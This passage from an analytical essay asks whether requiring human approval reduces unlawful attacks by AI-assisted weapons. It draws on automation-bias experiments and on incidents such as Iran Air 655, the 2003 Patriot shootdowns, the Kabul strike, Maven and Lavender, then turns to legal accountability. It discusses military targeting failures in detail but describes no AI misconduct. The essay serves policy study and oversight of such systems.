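Approval can be judged by how much it reduces unlawful attacks, as well as by its effect on casualties. Wrongful refusals don't affect this measure. If a share u of the weapon's nominations would lead to unlawful attacks without approval, and the approver catches a share c of those, the share falls to u·(1 − c). Someone who can only approve or refuse cannot add an unlawful attack, so if u is 5%, even an approver who catches 10% of errors cuts the share to 4.5%.

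Requiring approval can add unlawful attacks only indirectly. A commander whose strike is refused may order a different one that turns out to be unlawful. Delay may make a lawful attack unlawful, for example if a bus pulls up beside a targeted tank while the request is waiting and nobody rechecks the target. Designers or commanders may also lower their standards because they expect a person to check.

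Lower standards are the most worrying of these, because a small change can cancel the benefit of approval. Suppose engineers lower the score at which the model nominates a target, and the share of unlawful nominations rises. If the approver catches only 10% of errors, a rise from 5% to 5.6% is enough to make unlawful attacks more common than they were without approval. If the approver catches 60%, the share would have to grow to more than 2.5 times its old value.

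The number of unlawful attacks also depends on how many targets are nominated. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, is mainly concerned that armies will carry out far more lawful destruction, but the comparison also applies to errors. If 5% of the nominations were unlawful in both cases, the human-led process would produce five unlawful attacks a year with nobody checking, while the AI system would produce 365 even if approvers caught 60% of the errors.

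### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Laboratory experiments can provide some evidence about c and v, but hardly any about h, a or d. Most of the older experiments tested students or members of the public, but some recent ones tested people in uniform.

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Participants decided whether to approve strikes using target information from either the system or human intelligence officers. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and describes the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine.

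This finding counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It compares rates of approval rather than right and wrong decisions, so it does not provide a value for c or v. People who refuse more of a machine's proposals will probably stop more lawful attacks as well as more unlawful ones. The extra caution is not necessarily a bias. A careful approver should hesitate when many civilians may die, and perhaps the participants were too ready to believe the officers.

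The values of c and v may also differ considerably between approvers, even between two operators in the same room. According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables, posted in the comments on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

To measure errors directly, researchers need a task with a known answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. Each cadet had ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, the cadet received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets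 with 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier international survey.

In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to check the algorithm's advice. When that advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for members of the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI. An approver as resistant to wrong advice as the cadets would catch most errors that are visible on the screen.

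Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time, about as often as the public. This probably isn't a measure of wrongful refusal, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed. It covers 516 easy rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 with an algorithm's advice that the design should produce, given five easy rounds per cadet and such advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched answers, so keeping a right answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

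The cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right in the experiment, although Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An army that calls a weapon "extensively tested" may make its approvers less watchful, even if the tests didn't cover the conditions they face.

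In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others put 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on patrol. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips carried a correct or incorrect label of the kind that image-recognition software generates.

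The labels made no significant difference. Participants relied on what they saw, and were right in 77.6% of cases when the footage was clear and 69.4% when the researchers had darkened and blurred it. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake, even though later labels were often correct.

Participants often misjudged an unusually shaped camera by sight, and most would have shot the person holding it. When the person wore military clothing and the label on the screen was incorrect, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held the camera. In the blurred footage, it was 87% with the rifle and 20% with the camera. The case for an approver as a fail-safe depends on people and models making different mistakes, but an unusual object can fool both.

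The experiment was also too small to rule out a real effect of the labels, since only 27 people saw the blurred clips. They had an estimated 87% chance of being right about the person with the rifle when the label was incorrect and 70% when there was no label. This gap is large but may be due to random variation. Participants had plenty of time, and some complained that the clips felt slow.

### When people cannot check the machine

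People defer to a machine far more when they can't check its answer against anything in front of them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight grey images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they thought it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random.

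In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, the 423 participants did so 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly disposed to trust unreliable AI. But the participants had some reason to defer to the robot, since they had to remember a symbol and were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were wrong to think the robot competent, but they couldn't discover this during the task because they were never told whether it had been right.

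The result therefore applies best to an approver who sees a blurred thermal image and a score, and never finds out what the missile hit. Usefully, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies.

Experts can also defer to a machine when the evidence is in front of them. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

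These readers were doing their usual work with the image in front of them, yet even the best of them resisted fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Deciding whether a group of men with tools are fighters or farmers may leave as much room for doubt as grading a mammogram, though telling a bus from a tank leaves less.

People would make some of their errors after bad advice even without the advice. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games with or without help from a model. In the cases that the model misjudged, people were right 20.3% of the time with its help and 32.2% of the time without it. The model tended to fail on cases that were hard for everyone. If a weapon's errors follow the same pattern, hiding its recommendation from the approver would help the approver catch more of them, but most would still get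 through.

### Knowledge and training

Approvers who know more about AI do not always defer to it less. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the earlier survey that supplied the comparison group for West Point, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers more trusting than no course.

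West Point cadets get much more than that. They learn about both AI and making decisions in war, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain why they followed bad advice less often, though they say their experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course who earned a small bonus for taking part, and they may have differed from the public before they arrived at the academy.

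Teaching people about the task itself also helps. When the game testers received background knowledge about defects along with the model's help, their accuracy in the cases the model misjudged rose from 20.3% to 27.4%. This recovered a little over half of the accuracy they had lost in those cases because of the model's help. For an approver, the equivalent knowledge would be what local farm machinery looks like from above, or how civilians in the area usually travel.

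People can also pick up a faulty machine's errors. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from a biased AI and kept making the same kind of error after the help stopped. If a targeting model regularly mistook a certain type of civilian lorry for a troop carrier, an operator who had approved its nominations for months might keep making that mistake after engineers fixed the model.

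### Human-machine teams and the machine alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did well when people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating something.

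A weapon's accuracy is not enough to show that it should work without an approver, because a score for overall performance can treat all errors alike and the law does not. The invented approver described earlier stops 60% of unlawful nominations and refuses 5% of lawful ones. Alone, the weapon is right in 95% of its nominations. With the approver, 932.5 decisions in 1,000 are right, or about 93%, but the team carries out 60% fewer unlawful attacks than the weapon alone. In an experiment that counted only correct answers, this approver would appear to make the results worse.

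The meta-analysis does give reason to worry about wrongful refusals. If people often overrule a machine that is better than they are, v will be high, and the benefits of approval will depend on refusals having only minor consequences.

People and machines can also do better together if each judges separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI systems made different errors, which cancelled out. An approver's judgment is less independent if they first see the vehicle already boxed and labelled "tank".

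### Time, workload and fatigue

The psychologists Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested how the time available affects people's ability to correct a machine. (Alysha Hua is not the Hua who wrote about learning weapons.) They showed 129 people 78 pairs of photographs, for two, five or ten seconds per pair, and asked whether the two photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's decision, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

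The system's advice improved people's accuracy overall, and did so most when they had little time, but they were less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% after two seconds of viewing, 45.3% after five and 31.1% after ten. The differences between these falls were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two system errors at each viewing time. The researchers had placed the errors on pairs that had been difficult for a real system, so these pairs were probably hard for people too.

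Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a five-second pause, like the one Viteznik proposed, would be enough to catch a machine's mistakes. Viewing the photographs for five seconds protected people no better than viewing them for two. An approver might do better with a live picture, since the photographs in the experiment disappeared before anyone answered.

Workload has a similar effect, because more targets leave less time for each. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) had people use a given rule to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. When participants had more than about ten objects to classify in two minutes, or less than about twelve seconds for each, they did little better than guessing. At the pace that some army leaders hope for, one person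 working alone would have less than four seconds per target, though a full targeting cell would have more.

A rule that a person must approve every attack can therefore undermine its own purpose if nothing limits the number of nominations. Kaza and colleagues suggest sending the operator only the cases where a human decision is likely to help most. They compare the expected loss from letting the machine decide with that from asking the operator. The calculation is similar to the inequality above, since it weights the operator's misses and false alarms by how likely the object is to be hostile, and adds a penalty for the operator's time.

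In one of their examples, the penalty is 8 for treating a harmless object as hostile, 12 for missing a hostile one, and 0.5 for asking the operator. Suppose, using invented rates, that the operator recognises 80% of hostile objects and mistakes 10% of harmless ones for hostile. If the machine estimates a 50% chance that an object is hostile, the average penalty is 4 if it decides by itself and 2.1 if it asks the operator. At 95%, the averages are 0.4 and 2.8, so the machine should not ask.

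The conclusion depends on the penalties assigned to mistakes. If the penalty for treating a harmless object as hostile is 200 instead of 8, asking the operator is better even when the machine is 95% confident that the object is hostile, because the expected penalty is 3.8 with asking and 10 without. Someone has to choose these penalties, and an army that assigns a low one to mistaken attacks will find that its approvers are rarely worth consulting. The machine's percentages must also be accurate, and uncorrected scores often are not.

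In a second experiment, choosing cases this way gave significantly better results than a method that ignored what the machine had observed about each case. An army with an approval rule could still review every attack, and use the same ranking to give approvers more time for the doubtful nominations.

Fatigue is another problem for approvers. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with or without automatic cues that pointed to possible targets. The cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. As participants grew tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An approver might be more confident about a wrong target at the end of a shift than at the start, so asking how confident they feel would not reveal the error.

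A second approver may catch few errors that the first misses if both are looking at the same target highlighted by the machine. If each independently caught 60% of unlawful nominations, together they would catch 84%, but teammates influence each other, and the machine influences them both. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which some flight crews had automated cues and others used a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, crews that had them followed them more often and talked less among themselves before deciding.

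### Explanations and the order of judgement

*Black Box Warfare* found that participants became less averse to the AI system when it gave more information about the basis for its recommendation. Shereshevsky says more detailed information removed the gap between the system and human officers. According to the paper's abstract, participants also evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully.

This would reduce wrongful refusals. It is less clear whether it would also help people catch errors, because an explanation can make a bad nomination more persuasive as well as a good one. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective measures encourage people to verify the output independently.

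The game testers' results fit this. Testers could use a correct description of a scene to overrule the model's wrong judgement about whether it contained a defect, but a wrong description misled them. An approver would likewise gain more from a description they can check against the picture, such as "tracked vehicle, no turret visible, six people within ten metres", than from a statement that the model is 93% confident.

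Talbert's proposal to hide the machine's score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement also has some experimental support. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which participants judged the guilt of defendants with erroneous advice from an AI system. The advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making up their own minds.

However, recording a first judgement is not enough if people can freely change it. Participants at West Point, in the face-matching experiment and in Holbrook's experiments all gave their own answers before seeing the machine's. Holbrook's participants then changed most of the answers that differed from the robot's.

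An army could go further and forbid the attack whenever the operator's first, independent judgement disagreed with the machine. Suppose operators were as accurate as the people in Holbrook's first experiment, who were right 72% of the time, for both lawful and unlawful targets. They would stop 72% of unlawful attacks but also block 28% of lawful ones. If 5% of nominations were unlawful and each unlawful attack stopped avoided four casualties, approval would reduce casualties only if each wrongful refusal led to fewer than about 0.54 casualties on average. Few commanders would accept losing so many lawful attacks, even to make unlawful ones much rarer. The rule would work better if operators had clear pictures and enough time.

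### Rare errors

In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than an army would tolerate. Its advice was random in the simulated drone strikes, and 30% of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong. A weapon in service might propose an unlawful target one time in 20, or one time in 200.

People seem to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Conversely, the trainee officers in Australia became suspicious of every later label after they saw a single mistake.

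The last row of the table may therefore overstate the benefit of approval. It assumes that when the weapon improves and only 0.5% of its nominations are unlawful, the approver still catches 60% of them. If the approver has grown used to a reliable machine and catches only 10%, the break-even value of a falls from 0.24 to 0.04. The whole benefit would then be cancelled if one in every hundred wrongful refusals led to a substitute attack with four extra casualties. Approval would still prevent about one unlawful attack in every 2,000 nominations.

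### From volunteers to soldiers

Soldiers may catch a machine's errors more or less often than laboratory volunteers do. Soldiers have training and some have seen combat, and the West Point results suggest that people with military training resist bad advice better than the public. But those results come from cadets, and Kahn and colleagues recommend separately testing the sergeants and mid-career officers who might approve strikes. They also point out that an army could, through its procedures, instruct people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. The approver's own resistance to bias would then hardly matter.

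Participants in experiments of this kind are not under fire, do not answer to a commander who wants results, and do not spend months at a screen. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying threats. The Israeli experiments are closer to real conditions because they used military personnel and a realistic display, but the people who approved a strike knew that nobody would die.

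The studies agree that people resist a machine's mistakes best when the evidence is visible and they know what to look for, as the cadets did with the wing shapes. They also agree that people do badly when the picture is poor, the judgement is a matter of degree, or the machine has built up a reputation. So c seems to depend more on the whole arrangement, including the display, the workload and the weapon's record, than on the person, and a figure from one setting cannot be applied to another.

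An army could measure c and v for its own approvers by including nominations with known answers in an exercise. If the approvers catch around 60% of errors, the army needs about 92 unlawful nominations to estimate that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The share of unlawful nominations has to be realistic, because people are more alert when errors are common. If one nomination in twenty is unlawful, the exercise needs about 1,840 nominations, which would take a targeting cell a little under two hours at a thousand decisions an hour. If one in two hundred is unlawful, it needs about 18,400, which would take about eighteen hours at the same rate.

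## What happened when people approved machine-aided attacks

Official inquiries show how approvals have gone wrong in real operations, and the best of them cover cases where the level of automation varied widely. In one case a warship's computers displayed data, in another a missile battery could fire by itself, and in the Kabul case people picked out the target on drone video. Armies have published much less about newer software that uses machine learning to propose targets.

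### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force. The ship's Aegis combat system detected the plane 47 nautical miles away. The system's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting the code the airport's tower had assigned it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

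The crew believed they were watching an F-14 fighter. One operator had used equipment that signals aircraft to transmit a code, and had received one associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed the equipment at the Airbus while it was near the airport, but the zone from which the equipment accepted replies did not follow the aircraft. It stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code.

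Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and was busy with the gunboats for much of that time. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held back because the ship had not detected any fighter radar signals.

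About 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although it was still climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have seen on his console that it was climbing, but he passed the report on without checking. Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

Rogers's superior, the task force commander, also agreed to the attack after hearing that an F-14 was approaching, but told the ship to warn it first and had no time to verify the report. This second approval added little protection because it relied on the same mistaken identification as the first. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, sailors tracking the same aircraft took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. The frigate's captain judged it harmless, though partly because it would pass far from the Sides.

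The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General Crist of US Central Command, who reviewed the findings, thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also reviewed them and thought it probably was not. Crowe noted that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

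The case is evidence against this crew's handling of data, but it is not clear evidence for letting the computer decide. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. It would have spared the Airbus if programmed to spare anything climbing along an airway, but it would have fired, as the crew did, if programmed to attack any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles. The ship had the information Rogers needed, but the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended looking into a way for them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

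### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system needs an operator's approval for each attack in its semi-automatic mode, while in its automatic mode operators can only veto attacks. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned against this in a 1992 paper.

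On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Engineers had written broad criteria to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the jet's descent fit them.

The crew could check very little. They asked the jet for a coded reply and got none, probably because its transponder had lost power. They had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. These findings come from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

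The crew had about a minute to decide according to the inquiry, but ten seconds according to Viteznik. They were newly trained and were watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

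Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that a person had to check again before anything could fire. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a possible attack. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

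An army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, and thinks the launch crew probably never knew for certain what they had hit. The officer had in effect approved an attack without meaning to. The extra step failed because its designers had not made clear what "ready" would do. An approval rule would need to prevent that kind of confusion.

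The air force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more Patriots in that war, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the lack of launches is weak evidence that stricter approval worked. Hawley points out that a battery often has too little time to ask for permission before such a missile lands.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a poor match between the system and the war. The system's designers had expected heavy missile attacks. Instead, crews faced nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could be deadly. The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), reports that operational tests had already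 revealed the misclassification problem, but that warnings about it had not been included in operators' training.

Removing the operators would not have saved the Tornado, since they did what the computer indicated. A crew with better information, or one trained to wait, might have saved it. Automation did well against ballistic missiles. The Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A single battery could reasonably have required approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft, while firing at ballistic missiles unless a person vetoed it, but only if the system could tell the two apart. In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

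### The Kabul drone strike

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows what can go wrong when people make the whole decision. The published findings mention no software that nominated the target. Three days before the strike, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the city's airport. Analysts had drone video and more than 60 intelligence reports from the previous 36 hours, several of which warned of an attack with a white Toyota Corolla.

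That morning, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that analysts linked to the Islamic State. The Americans were watching the compound with as many as six Reaper drones, and they then followed the car for about eight hours, according to a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021). They saw men load items into the car and took the items for explosives. The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and one of his stops was at an office of the charity Nutrition and Education International.

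Janes reports that a team in Qatar ran the surveillance and that the American ground commander at the airport approved the strike. The team could compare the video with other intelligence but had nobody on the ground to look inside the car. At 4:51 p.m., the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a missile hit it at 4:53. The team had counted two adult men at the scene, but the explosion killed three men and seven children.

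The team watched the car for eight hours but had only two minutes to see who else was in the courtyard. A review of the video showed a child there two minutes before the launch (Stars and Stripes, 2021). General McKenzie, who led Central Command, insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", which is true of the identification of the car but not of the check for bystanders. Watching a target for hours can make people surer of it without showing them who will be nearby when they strike.

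The air force's inspector general interviewed 22 people who had been directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports that he found no violation of the laws of war, but did find errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). Janes quotes him as explaining that the mistake was connecting the intelligence to that particular house and car. He did not question the intelligence itself.

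The team therefore had time to question the identification, and its commander had the authority to refuse, but they mainly lacked the willingness to doubt. The inspector general recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. An autonomous weapon set to attack white Corollas leaving that compound would have struck the same car, perhaps on a busy street. Software that marked every person in the video might have helped if it had detected the child and someone had then stopped the strike.

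### Software that proposes targets

In Kabul people chose the target themselves, but decision-support software can point them to targets they would have missed. An early example came in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. While most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, Project Maven's image-recognition software flagged a nearby vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the people inside as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

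It is not publicly known what the commander could see or how long the decision took. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never published the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, the software made possible an attack on a car that would otherwise probably have driven on. Human approval did not stop the attack, and the helicopters would presumably have attacked without the approval step too.

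Israel's Lavender system is the most disputed case. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call in April 2024 that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure from a manual check of several hundred names.

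The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. No public inquiry has settled which account is accurate.

If the officers' account is right, 3,700 people were wrongly marked (10% of 37,000), though the army did not necessarily attack all of them. Confirming that a target is male would catch hardly any of these errors if most of the people wrongly marked were men. The 10% figure reportedly came from checking whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also has civilian members, so the share of unlawful targets could be higher. Giving approvers an hour and access to the underlying intelligence might change the results a lot, but removing them would change little because they lack both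 time and information.

The United States has since used such software on a much larger scale. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that staff used it to choose an aircraft. The difference matters when judging the American strike on a girls' school in Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the preliminary finding described earlier is that people missed a fence, and nobody has publicly established what part AI played.

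### Drones that finish an attack without a link

The war in Ukraine has produced a type of weapon that falls between decision support and autonomy. Jamming often cuts the radio link to a small attack drone as it nears its target, so some drones carry software that can complete the attack without the link. The operator selects a vehicle on the video, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself on the final approach, even if the operator loses the video.

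A person has chosen the target and approved the attack, so this is not an autonomous weapon in the full sense. But the operator may lose the ability to cancel it. If the link drops 400 metres from the target, a drone flying at 20 metres a second has 20 seconds left to fly, and nobody can intervene if the software switches from tracking an army lorry to tracking a bus behind it. An approval rule would not solve this unless it also limited how long a drone could keep flying after losing its link.

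Outsiders cannot easily judge how often the locks go wrong, because much of the public evidence is video that drone units choose to release. The units have little reason to release footage of their mistakes.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Measuring how often approvers catch unlawful attacks requires counting both the attacks they stopped and those they let through, but inquiries examine almost only the second group. The correct judgement aboard the Sides in the Gulf in 1988 is on record only because the Vincennes shot the aircraft down. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in one week that July. If other crews became suspicious of an airliner and then changed their minds, hardly anyone would have had a reason to record it.

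The same errors can also look common or rare depending on the denominator. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. There were 41,000 friendly flights, so the rate per flight was about one in 20,000. Neither figure measures how often an operator's doubts prevented a launch.

There is also no comparison group that faced the same targets without human approval. The closest substitute is a comparison over time, such as Shabibi's comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, which come from the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

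Deaths roughly tripled, but deaths per strike rose by only about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Even that increase may have little to do with software, because earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules for strikes applied. The US military also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). People approved strikes both before and after Maven arrived, so the comparison could at best show the effect of the software, not of approval.

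First accounts of an attack are unreliable too. The Vincennes initially reported destroying an F-14 that was descending through 7,800 feet. Several of its crew remembered that altitude, and the inquiry traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Investigators could correct the account because Aegis had recorded the flight second by second. An army that kept such records for every nominated target, including those its approvers refused, could learn much more about its approval step. It would still struggle to check the refusals, because if an officer spares a car and it drives away, the army may never find out who was in it.

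## Whether approval makes someone answerable

Legal responsibility for an attack depends on more than who approved it. Supporters of approval rules often argue that approval makes somebody answerable for each attack, but no court convicted any of the people who approved the attacks on the Iran Air Airbus, the British Tornado and the car in Kabul.

### Three kinds of responsibility

An unlawful attack can make an individual guilty of a war crime, a commander guilty of failing to control subordinates, and a state responsible under international law. The requirements in this table come mainly from Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) and *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024).

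| Kind of responsibility | What a court must find | What a recorded approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal liability | The person committed, ordered or planned a criminal act with the required state of mind | The name of the person who authorised the strike, and evidence of what they saw |
| A commander's liability for subordinates | A subordinate under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and the commander knew or had reason to know but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it | A human subordinate who is capable of committing a crime, and a pattern of approvals that may have given the commander warning |
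| State responsibility | The act is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations | Little about attribution, since the acts of armed forces count as the state's anyway, but evidence of whether they took precautions |

A commander can be liable for failing to prevent a subordinate's crime, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Human Rights Watch therefore concludes that a commander cannot be liable in this way if a drone attacks civilians by itself. Having a human subordinate approve the attack removes that obstacle only if the approver is guilty of a crime. The commander may also be directly guilty for ordering the attack, whether or not anyone else approved it.

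### The mental element

A crime generally consists of an act and a state of mind. Approving an attack helps to establish the act, which may be missing when a supervisor has only a veto and does not use it.

Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the law seems to treat failing to act like committing a crime only if the crime is defined by its result, such as a death. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines unlawful attacks by conduct, such as directing an attack against civilians. A supervisor who watched a drone dive at a bus and did not stop it might therefore escape conviction at the ICC. Additional Protocol I defines its version of the crime partly by death or serious injury, which leaves more room to convict the supervisor.

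The state of mind is harder to establish. Unless another provision applies, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

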